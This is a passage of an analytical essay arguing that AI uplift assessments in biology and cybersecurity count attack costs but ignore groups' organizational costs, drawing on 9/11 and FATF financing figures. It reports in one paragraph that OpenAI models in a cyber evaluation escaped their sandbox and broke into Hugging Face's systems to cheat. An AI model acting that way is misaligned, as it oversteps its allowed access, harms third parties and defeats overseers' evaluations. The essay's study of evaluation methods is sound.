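# Whether AI uplift assessments miss the organizational costs of sustained malicious campaigns

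## Attack costs and organizational costs

AI developers and some governments test whether a new AI model would help someone carry out a harmful attack, such as releasing a pathogen or breaking into a hospital's network. They want to estimate uplift, which is how much the model increases a person's or group's ability to cause harm beyond what they could do without it. An uplift assessment is any test, trial or written analysis that tries to estimate this, before or after the model's release. Each assessment relies on a threat model, the assessor's written account of who would attack, with what resources and by what steps. A threat model that follows one attack from the first idea to the damage can leave out much of what attackers spend. Groups that attack repeatedly also have to find recruits, pay wages, arrange transport and maintain a safe place to work, even when no attack is under way.

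The September 11, 2001 attacks cost al-Qaeda far less than running the organization did. The US government's 9/11 Commission reported in *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland*, a chapter of its 2004 final report, that the plotters spent between $400,000 and $500,000 over nearly two years. The same chapter gives the CIA's estimate that al-Qaeda as a whole cost about $30 million a year to run before the attacks. On those figures, the plot took less than one percent of what the organization spent while preparing it. The rest went on fighters' salaries, training camps, airfields, vehicles, arms, manuals and, above all, payments to the Taliban, the movement that then ruled most of Afghanistan. Al-Qaeda paid the Taliban roughly $10 million to $20 million a year for permission to stay, at least twenty times the total cost of the plot.

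The $30 million figure is uncertain. The Commission staff report *Al Qaeda's Means and Methods to Raise, Move, and Use Money* says that US intelligence agencies could not estimate the group's total income even after the attacks, and that American officials had wrongly believed for years that Osama bin Laden had a $300 million fortune. But even if al-Qaeda had cost only $10 million a year to run, the plot would have taken no more than about 2.5 percent of its spending.

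Other attacks cost far less. The staff estimated that the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa cost about $10,000 and the 2002 Bali bombings about $20,000, but warned that such figures leave out "overhead" such as camp training and recruitment. *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot* explains why the September 11 total leaves out camp training. The camps existed independently of the plot, so only the extra cost of training these hijackers belonged in the total, and any figure for that would have been little more than a guess.

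The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, made the same distinction in its 2008 report *Terrorist Financing*. It separated the money that pays for specific operations from the broader costs of building and maintaining an organization and promoting its ideology. The distinction is useful well beyond terrorism. Any threat actor (a person, group or state agency that tries to cause the harm in question) has attack costs, which are the materials, tools, time and skill spent on one attack. A threat actor that wants a sustained campaign, with repeated attacks over months or years, usually also has organizational costs, which are what it must keep spending to exist between attacks.

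### Recruitment, safe haven, logistics and payroll

The FATF's *Financing of Recruitment for Terrorist Purposes* counts recruiters' upkeep, the production of recruitment material, goods and services that help new members join quickly, and payments to recruits or hired experts among the costs of recruitment. It adds that some groups need very little money for any of this. A group must also vet, train and absorb the people it attracts. According to the FATF's *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025), foreign fighters nearly doubled the size of the Islamic State's Somali branch during 2024. The growth then seems to have slowed, partly because the branch had trouble integrating them.

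A safe haven is a territory, a legal status or a tolerant government that shields a group from arrest or destruction. Al-Qaeda paid the Taliban for one, and in return the Taliban resisted international pressure to expel bin Laden. Some groups instead seize territory and tax the people who live there, but the FATF notes that holding territory can also bring new expenses, such as fighters' salaries and public works.

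Logistics covers the movement and supply of people, goods and money. Al-Qaeda ran a passport office at Kandahar airport, and the 9/11 Commission listed the ability to move people among the requirements for an attack on that scale. Logistical shortages are not always shortages of cash. After 2001 al-Qaeda relied more on couriers to carry its money, and the Commission's staff found evidence that a shortage of trusted couriers caused significant delays, especially for operatives in distant places.

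Payroll starts with members' regular pay and tends to expand to other payments. The FATF lists support for the families of dead or imprisoned fighters, and payments to get detainees released, among the expenses of large networks. Payroll records survive for al-Qaeda in Iraq. An organization that pays people also has to monitor its spending. Al-Qaeda had a finance committee under a trained accountant, Sheikh Qari Sa'id, whom the Commission's staff describe as notoriously tightfisted. Sa'id once vetoed $1,500 for a trip to obtain visas for the September 11 attacks, probably without knowing the trip's purpose, and bin Laden had to overrule him.

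### A small model of a campaign

If attacks become cheaper, does a group carry out more of them? That depends on what it is short of. Let *N* be the number of attacks a group can carry out in a month:

$$N = \min\left(\frac{B-F}{c},\ \frac{L}{k}\right)$$

Here *B* is the monthly budget, *F* the overhead (the organizational costs), *c* the cost of one attack, *L* the number of trained people available and *k* the number of people each attack needs. The first fraction is the number of attacks the group can pay for after covering its overhead. The second is the number it can staff if each person takes part in one attack a month. The smaller of the two limits the number of attacks per month. The binding constraint is therefore whichever shortage produces the smaller number, and relieving any other shortage changes little.

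A hypothetical group has a budget of $100,000 and overhead of $80,000. Each attack costs $2,000 and requires three of the group's 30 trained people. The $20,000 left after overhead is enough for 10 attacks, and the group also has enough trained people to staff 10.

| Change to the invented group | Attacks it can pay for | Attacks it can staff | Attacks per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
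| Attack cost halved to $1,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Trained people doubled to 60 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Attack cost halved and people doubled | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Overhead cut to $60,000 and people doubled | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Attack cost halved and two people per attack | 20 | 15 | 15 |

If a group is limited by how many people it has, halving the cost of an attack, *c*, does not by itself increase the number of attacks it can carry out. For a group of 60 people, the same saving doubles that number. An assessor who measured only the fall in *c* would report the same large effect for both groups, which would overstate the effect for the group that is short of people.

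In the fifth row, cutting overhead by a quarter does as much for this group as halving the cost of an attack. Overhead takes up four fifths of its budget, so a one percent saving there frees $800 and raises the number of attacks it can afford by four percent, while a one percent saving on *c* raises that number by about one percent. In general, the effect of a small saving on overhead, relative to an equal percentage saving on attacks, is *F* divided by (*B* − *F*). That ratio would be very high for an organization that spent its money as al-Qaeda did before 2001.

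The table generously assigns no cost to the 30 extra people. Suppose the $80,000 of overhead consists of $20,000 in fixed costs and a wage of $2,000 for each of the 30 members, and that the group can hire anyone it can pay. Each attack then costs *c* plus the wages of the three people who carry it out, or $2,000 + 3 × $2,000 = $8,000. After fixed costs, the group has $80,000 left, enough for 10 attacks, as before. Halving *c* lowers the cost per attack only to $7,000, enough for 11 attacks. Needing two people per attack instead of three lowers it to $6,000, enough for 13, and halving the wage lowers it to $5,000, enough for 16. So even where recruits are plentiful, wages can offset most of the benefit of a cheaper attack.

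The 9/11 Commission's findings fit the idea that people can be scarcer than money. Its staff knew of no evidence that a shortage of cash had ever interrupted an al-Qaeda attack, and just before the flights the hijackers sent about $26,000 back to one of the men who had financed them. Suitable people were harder to find. The first two operatives were veteran fighters who lacked the necessary technical skill. The Commission inferred that bin Laden and his military chief, Mohammed Atef, probably understood this when they quickly gave the central roles to four newcomers from Hamburg, one of whom never obtained a US visa. This is a single plot, and much of the account comes from prisoner interrogations, which the Commission treated with caution. Still, it suggests that *L* should count only people who are fit for the particular job and able to get to where it must be done, and that this number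 can be tiny even when an organization's training camps are full.

The model is also crude in treating overhead as a pure burden. Groups can cut overhead, and sometimes have to. After 2001 al-Qaeda no longer paid the Taliban or ran large camps, and the Commission's staff relayed a tentative estimate that its budget had fallen to a few million dollars a year, though it could still fund attacks. The FATF (2018) linked the Islamic State's loss of territory to a continuing fall in its daily bureaucratic expenses. Neither group was better off for the saving, because the camps and territory had also supplied trained people, so when *F* fell, *L* was likely to fall later. A technology that let a group train the same number of recruits for less would reduce overhead without reducing the supply of trained people.

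Published risk models include a quantity similar to *N*. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the number of attempted attacks by the number of actors, and defines "volume uplift" as that product with AI divided by that product without it. The ratio captures growth in attack volume whatever its cause. The campaign model adds a reason why the ratio might stay at one even as every attack gets cheaper.

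### What assessments measure, and what AI could change

The methods used in uplift assessments suggest that they measure only *c*. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three methods: automated tests, in which the model answers questions or works through multi-step tasks; expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help; and human uplift trials. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes the trials as controlled comparisons between a group with access to the model and a group without it. In all three methods, assessors observe people, or the model alone, doing the technical work of an attack, and the time and skill this work takes are part of *c*.

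Proposals for better tests mostly refine the same measurement. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks, recommends separate scores for acquiring information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovering from failure, but it does not list wages or recruitment. It also recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user, on the ground that organized groups can pool skills and infrastructure to turn information into operational capacity, while lone actors remain short of expertise and physical skill. This is a step toward accounting for *L* and *k*, because the result would then depend on whom the user works with.

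In the assessors' favour, a trial with novices can provide evidence about the people available to a group as well as about cost. If a novice with a model can do a specialist's work, a group that lacked specialists has in effect gained trained people, and *L* rises. If one member can do the work of two, *k* falls. But the trial yields only a score for the novice. Estimating the number of attacks from that score requires knowing how many willing and trusted novices the group has, and whether a lack of specialists was what limited it.

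It also matters which of *F*, *L* and *k* AI could change. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) that AI "does not replace organizational infrastructure", because advanced operations need trust, coordination, financing and real-world experience. It also expects AI to matter most in areas that include propaganda, recruitment and organizational maintenance. These claims are consistent in the model, because software that writes and translates recruitment material can lower *F* without supplying the trust that turns a sympathizer into a usable member of *L*. Tools that take over translation, drafting or research can lower *k* for some kinds of operation but not others. CSIS also expects AI to help terrorists raise money through fraud, which would increase *B* and could allow more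 attacks without any gain in technical skill.

These are forecasts, and CSIS cautions that most propaganda fails and that producing it more efficiently does not guarantee that it persuades anyone. How far AI has eased *F*, *L* or *k* is a factual question, and the answer can differ between threat actors.

It may differ most for actors who need only one success, arguably including the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo with its weapons programme. Attacks per month matter little to such a group. It has to survive long enough for one good attempt, and anything that improves the odds of that attempt is valuable even if the group could never muster the resources for a second. The FATF observes that individuals and small unaffiliated cells have minimal financial needs and can do without a larger organization's support. For someone working alone, *F* is close to zero and *L* and *k* are both one. The result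 then depends almost entirely on *c*, which includes the attacker's own skill, so an assessment that measures only *c* measures the right thing.

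## Biology uplift trials and the thresholds they serve

If researchers in a controlled uplift trial randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI model, the two groups should differ only in access to the model, apart from chance. A gap in their results is then good evidence of what the model added.

The size of the gap depends on who takes part, because a model that transforms a beginner's work may do little for a specialist. It also depends on what the comparison group may use. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend letting that group use search engines, documentation and other ordinary tools, so that the trial does not make unaided people look worse than they are. They also recommend running the model alone on the same task, to find out whether the people contribute anything or merely pass on its answers. Their measure of uplift is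 a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no gain. If unaided people cannot do the task, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability.

Researchers also have to choose a safe substitute task to measure success, because they cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon. Written answers and plans are cheap to collect and score. Laboratory work costs much more, but it tests whether people can act on the model's output.

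### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported what was then the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. They could search, watch videos and read discussion forums, but they could not post questions, and network filters blocked chatbots.

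Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The researchers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically unrelated, so the products could not be combined into anything dangerous. They set a goal for each task but gave no instructions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

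The main measure of success was completing the three middle tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was statistically significant, at 79.7 percent against 62.5 percent (P = 0.025). In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this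 kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval (the range that has a 95 percent probability under their statistical model) from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they gave up or ran out of time, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. Both intervals above have an upper limit of 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a fivefold effect, but weak evidence against a twofold one, for novices using mid-2025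 models in a laboratory that someone else provides.

### Written tests and newer models

Tests on paper or on a screen have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a UK government study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a controlled trial that found an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, one of the models that novices in the laboratory also had.

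The difference may arise because biology requires skills that people learn only through hands-on practice, or because the models gave the novices bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, which only 12 of the 77 people completed. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But they found that only 29 had gone on to use materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded. Many of the rest had gone wrong at a step that required only reasoning. According to the reanalysis, 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

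Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of a newer model, but without laboratory work. Novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with help from either Beam, which Reflection was about to release, or Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, though it acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. Such a trial cannot establish this, because comparing two models does not show how much either helps novices beyond what they could find on the internet. The conclusion therefore has to rest on how well a small number of people met a checklist of 14 requirements. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

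Researchers running trials like the one with 153 novices struggle to keep up with new models. One of its co-authors, writing for the evaluation organization METR (2026), notes that developers launched four new frontier models during that trial. The co-author proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether assessors still interpret the faster written tests correctly.

### Two RAND studies

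The research organization RAND has published two studies that seem to disagree about the risk. In 2024 Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest reported an experiment in which red teams, playing the attackers, planned a biological attack. Some teams used the web and an AI model, while others used only the web. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that the experiment had 15 teams and found no significant uplift (P = 0.64). The models tested are now long out of date.

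In December 2025 Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, also writing for RAND, argued that assessments were underestimating the danger. They looked at past cases in which people without formal training had done difficult technical work, and checked whether AI models could accurately describe the steps of a biological project. They did not compare people with and without AI. They concluded that the models could describe the steps accurately, and that assessors had put too much faith in hands-on skill as a barrier.

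These findings can both be true because the studies addressed different questions. Mouton and his co-authors asked whether teams with AI planned better than teams without it. They could find no improvement because the web already contained what the teams needed, or because no team could produce a good plan. Brent and McKelvey asked whether the models could supply the knowledge, regardless of what other sources were available.

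Later evidence partly supports Brent and McKelvey. More than half of the internet-only novices in the Boston trial learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a teacher. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. But the trial transcripts suggest that mid-2025 models gave worse guidance than Brent and McKelvey believed, at least to people who could not tell a good answer from a bad one.

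Neither RAND study measured what a group needs to keep operating. A red team can include a laboratory and staff in its plan without paying for them.

### The attackers in the thresholds

Developers use uplift results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their safety policies call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, for known weapons, applies when a model could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and deploy it. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. The wording does not mention money, premises or time.

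The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, and for it Anthropic describes an organization, a well-resourced team that has, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches the threshold if it lets such a team do work that would "otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Anthropic therefore assumes the team has money and ordinary scientific staff, and treats recruiting the top specialist as the binding constraint. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to match its threat model more closely, but it still does not specify where the team would work, how it would avoid arrest or how long it would have to pay its scientists.

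The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a less organized attacker. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. The definition does not mention budget, colleagues, premises or time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework did take resources into account by referring to attackers with low to medium resources, but the threshold itself did not specify how much money or how many people that meant.

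The thresholds and trials also compare the model with different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for its higher threshold. The Boston trial used the internet of 2025 without chatbots, and Reflection used a rival AI model. The same model could show large uplift against one baseline and none against another.

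A trial with novices fits OpenAI's threshold and Anthropic's lower one reasonably well, though both thresholds also cover parts of an attack beyond the laboratory work. Such a trial provides little evidence about well-resourced teams. METR's author says studies of expert teams will be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

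### What the participants did not have to pay for

Hong and colleagues state that they left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and that their results do not show that participants could establish a laboratory on their own. Participants were given both, along with other things. The table compares what the researchers provided with what a real group would have to find for itself.

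| Provided in the trial | What a real group would need | Organizational cost |
|---|---|---|
| A fully equipped laboratory | Premises where nobody asks questions | Safe haven |
| An inventory of materials | Suppliers, deliveries and storage | Logistics |
| Hourly pay and a completion bonus | Wages for as long as the work lasts | Payroll |
| Open advertising for participants | Willing people whom the group can trust | Recruitment |
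| Ethical approval and a lawful purpose | Protection from arrest | Safe haven |
| Safety training and harmless materials | A way to keep staff alive and undetected | Internal control and logistics |
| Staff to handle and test samples | More trained people | Recruitment and payroll |

METR's author says the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took the full attention of four people for more than a year. Much of that work went into measuring 153 people fairly, so the figure is not an estimate of what a weapons programme would cost. Even for this lawful project with willing funders, the author considers talent, especially people who are good at running operations, a greater obstacle to further trials than money.

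In some respects the participants were more limited than a real group would be. They could not ask a colleague, contact an expert or study the tasks at home. Their 39 sessions totaled 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. A group that could pay its members for two years could give them far more practice and let them specialize.

### Is it right to hold organization constant?

Assessors can defend this design on two grounds. Giving both groups the same laboratory, pay and materials lets them isolate the effect of the model. A cautious assessor may also prefer to assume that the attacker already has these things, because some attackers may.

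The argument about isolation is correct as far as it goes. If one group had a better laboratory, nobody could tell whether the laboratory or the model had made the difference. What the trial isolates, however, is the model's effect on people who already have everything else. Let *q* be the chance that a group manages to assemble its people, premises and supplies, and *s* the chance that it then completes the technical work. The chance of doing both is *q* × *s*. With a subscript of 1 for a group with AI and 0 for a group without it, the uplift over the whole effort is

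$$U = \frac{q_1}{q_0} \times \frac{s_1}{s_0}$$

A laboratory trial estimates only the second fraction, *s*. Suppose that AI raises *s* from 5 percent to 10 percent, and that a group has a 10 percent chance of getting as far as a working laboratory. If AI has no effect on that chance, the overall probability of success rises from 0.5 percent to 1 percent. It doubles, as *s* does in the trial, but the gain is half a percentage point instead of five. If AI also doubles the chance of getting a laboratory running, by helping with purchasing or by replacing a technician, the overall probability rises to 2 percent, so the true uplift is fourfold, although a trial would still show a twofold uplift.

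In statistical terms, such a trial measures a direct effect and leaves out any effect AI has through the organization. If organizing is hard and AI does not make it easier, the trial's ratio is right but the increase in danger is smaller than it looks. The trial understates the uplift if AI does make organizing easier.

An uplift trial cannot detect whether AI changes how often groups attempt attacks, because the researchers recruit all the participants and pay them to try. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, calculate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the attempt rate times the success rate times the severity. They judge, with moderate confidence, that AI help with planning will probably raise both the attempt rate and the success rate.

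Forecasters seem to make some allowance for what trials leave out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they considered a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely if a future study were to find fivefold uplift. This is weak evidence that other shortages would still hold most attackers back, because novices with chatbots are only one possible source of such an outbreak.

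The argument from caution is strongest when a trial finds that people fail. If novices cannot do the work with a free laboratory, unlimited attempts and unfiltered models, then similar novices who must also hide and find suppliers should do no better in the same time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) similarly argues that to rule out misuse, evaluators must be better than attackers at finding a model's dangerous abilities, and that it helps if they have access attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training.

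But the trial combines the premises and payroll of an established organization with the skills of a beginner working alone, and few real attackers would have that combination. An organization that could afford a laboratory would probably hire scientists, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Scientists may gain less from a model because they already know more, or they may gain more because they can recognize its mistakes and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues raise the second possibility. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. The cases do not establish that anyone planned an attack, but they suggest that novices are not the only users who matter. Assuming that an attacker has a laboratory is therefore cautious only if the assessor also assumes that the attacker has the staff a laboratory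 usually employs.

Assuming that a group already has premises, supplies and money for wages also hides the difference between one attack and a campaign. A group that can pay for these for one attempt may not be able to pay for them for ten. An assessor who makes this assumption cannot tell whether the model makes a single attack or a campaign more likely.

CSIS recommends that evaluations state which resources an attacker already has and which bottleneck the model weakens. Assessors could also vary some of the conditions they now hold fixed. Vaccaro and colleagues' design allows for teams as well as individuals, so a trial could compare two people with AI against three without it and estimate *k*, the number of people an attack needs. OpenAI has begun to test how much of this work a model can do itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how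 much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. A simulation still provides equipment and supplies for free, but a model that took over much of the work in a real laboratory would reduce the number of people a group had to recruit and pay.

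## Cyber evaluations and risk models that count attackers' costs

Unlike the biology trials, some cybersecurity assessments try to put a price on attacks. At Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argued that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could sharply cut the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or difficult. (The lead author is Mikel Rodriguez, not the Rodriguez who re-examined the Boston trial.)

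### How DeepMind prices an intrusion

Rodriguez and colleagues propose choosing a set of typical cyberattacks, working out which stages are expensive for the attacker, and testing whether a new AI model makes those stages cheaper.

To choose a set of attacks, the researchers studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts by real attackers to use AI, together with data on past break-ins. They looked for attacks that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to become easier with AI. They settled on seven types, including phishing, malware (which covers ransomware) and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic. They divided attacks into stages using the Cyberattack Chain, a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. In this model, the attacker first does reconnaissance on the target, then prepares and delivers malicious software, breaks in and controls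 the victim's machines. In the final stage, "actions on objectives", the attacker steals, encrypts or destroys what they came for.

Next, to find the bottlenecks, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017 and the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020. For each stage, they estimated the number of days a median Google security expert would need without AI, plus direct expenses such as hardware and infrastructure. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 percent of the attack's total cost.

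Preparing the malicious software accounted for the largest share of the total cost, averaging 36 percent, and was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks. Reconnaissance averaged 19 percent and was a bottleneck in seven. The final stage averaged 18 percent, but only 11 percent without SolarWinds. These figures are rough because only one or two experts made the estimates for each attack.

The researchers then chose 50 hacking challenges that test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. In each challenge, the model had 30 commands to find a hidden piece of text. Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, a Google model of the time, solved 11 of the 50: six of the ten easiest, four of the 28 at medium difficulty and one of the 12 hard ones. It did best at avoiding detection and attribution (40 percent) and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6 percent). Rodriguez and colleagues judged that it could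 not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

The method is supposed to produce a "cost differential score" for the model. They published solve rates and a heat map of where savings looked possible, but did not estimate how many dollars the model would save an attacker. To do that, they would also need to know how long a person would spend checking and repairing the model's work.

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models went from 27 percent on one set of capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone was doubling every few months. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its own cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into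 the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its highest cyber threshold. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) noted that OpenAI had placed its earlier systems one level lower.

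The models that broke into Hugging Face had no organizational costs of their own. OpenAI provided the computers they ran on, the models weren't paid wages, and there was no stolen money to hide. A criminal group using an equally capable model would have to pay for the computing and find a way to profit from the break-in.

### What the price includes

DeepMind's cost estimates include some of a criminal group's running costs. They include wages only for days spent working on the intrusion, not for time spent waiting for the next job, recruiting colleagues or keeping the accounts. They also include infrastructure as a direct expense of the attack that uses it, although a group that rents servers all year also pays for them in quiet months.

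The framework leaves out money laundering. The chain stops once the attacker has taken or encrypted the data, but an extortionist still has to negotiate, collect the ransom and turn it into money they can safely spend. This makes little difference for the espionage operations among the 13 cases, but it could matter a great deal for ransomware. Rodriguez and colleagues list hiding who carried out an attack as a difficulty for some types of attack. This is the closest the framework comes to covering safe havens, since a group whose government leaves it alone has less need to hide.

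The choice of salary also affects which stages look expensive. Suppose an attack takes 40 days of skilled work and $10,000 worth of rented servers. At $500,000 a year, or $2,000 for each of 250 working days, the labour costs $80,000 and the servers make up 11 percent of the total. At $25,000 a year, the labour costs $4,000 and the servers make up 71 percent. A free AI model that did all the skilled work would save an attacker paying the higher salary 89 percent of the total, but one paying the lower salary only 29 percent. Using one standard worker made the experts' estimates comparable and is a reasonable way to rank stages by effort, but it is a poor guide to how much a group with low wages would save.

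### When a "campaign" is a single intrusion

A model may be able to solve many short challenges and still fail at a long operation, where an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. The security company that supplied DeepMind's 50 challenges, then called Pattern Labs, has since built a benchmark for longer operations under its new name. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* has three levels:

| Level | What the model has to do | What evaluators learn |
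|---|---|---|
| Task | Use one skill, such as writing a piece of code | Whether it has the basic skill |
| Path | Complete a sequence of steps along one route | Whether it can plan and make decisions |
| Campaign | Carry out a full simulated attack with several possible routes, obstacles and uncertainty | Whether it can adapt and recover from mistakes |

Irregular's researchers start with real incidents and work out what the attackers decided and what limited them. They turn this into an attack tree, a branching diagram of possible steps and the conditions for each. They then build a new private network with realistic software, defensive tools and simulated employees. During the test, they record when the model loses track of the situation, takes a wrong branch or plans its way into a dead end.

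In cybersecurity, "campaign" often means a single operation with many stages, and Irregular uses it that way. The simulated attack doesn't require anyone to earn money for another attack, replace an arrested colleague or move to a new country. Doing very well at the campaign level is therefore not evidence that a model could help a group survive for a year.

The results may still be informative about how many people a group needs. Irregular tests "orchestration", which means choosing and combining techniques as new information comes in. In a human team, a leader would do much of this. If a model can do it reliably, one person might run an operation that used to take several, which would lower *k* in the campaign model. Irregular acknowledges that it does not yet comprehensively test several copies of a model working together, which would be the closest equivalent to a team. It also concentrates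 on attackers with little skill. It distinguishes actor types, from non-experts to nation-state teams, mainly by skill, and describes only the state team as having resources.

### Do the thresholds mention scale?

OpenAI's thresholds partly account for attackers' costs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, quotes the April 2025 wording, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026. A model reaches the "High" level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities. To reach the "Critical" level, a model must either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a high-level goal. The "Critical" definition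 does not mention bottlenecks to scaling.

The High threshold, read literally, could apply to organizational costs. For example, a shortage of people to negotiate with victims could keep a ransomware group from growing, and a model that did the negotiating would remove that bottleneck to scaling. But both examples in the definition are technical. When OpenAI later explained what it meant by High, it described models that can create working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions, and did not mention scaling.

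The Frontier Model Forum finds that thresholds across the industry mostly cover AI that helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or AI that carries out attacks by itself. The Forum notes that developers generally say little about highly skilled and well-resourced groups, although these groups may be able to do the most harm.

A few thresholds refer to money or time. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, compares published thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 draft proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key tasks. The company later removed this test, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. Magic, a developer of AI coding models, includes in its thresholds a tenfold drop in an expert attacker's cost of finding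 unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure.

A tenfold saving on technical work can be a much smaller saving for the whole group. Let *p* be the share of a group's spending that goes on this work, and *r* the factor by which AI makes it cheaper. For the same number of attacks, the group's new costs as a share of its old costs are

$$(1-p) + \frac{p}{r}$$

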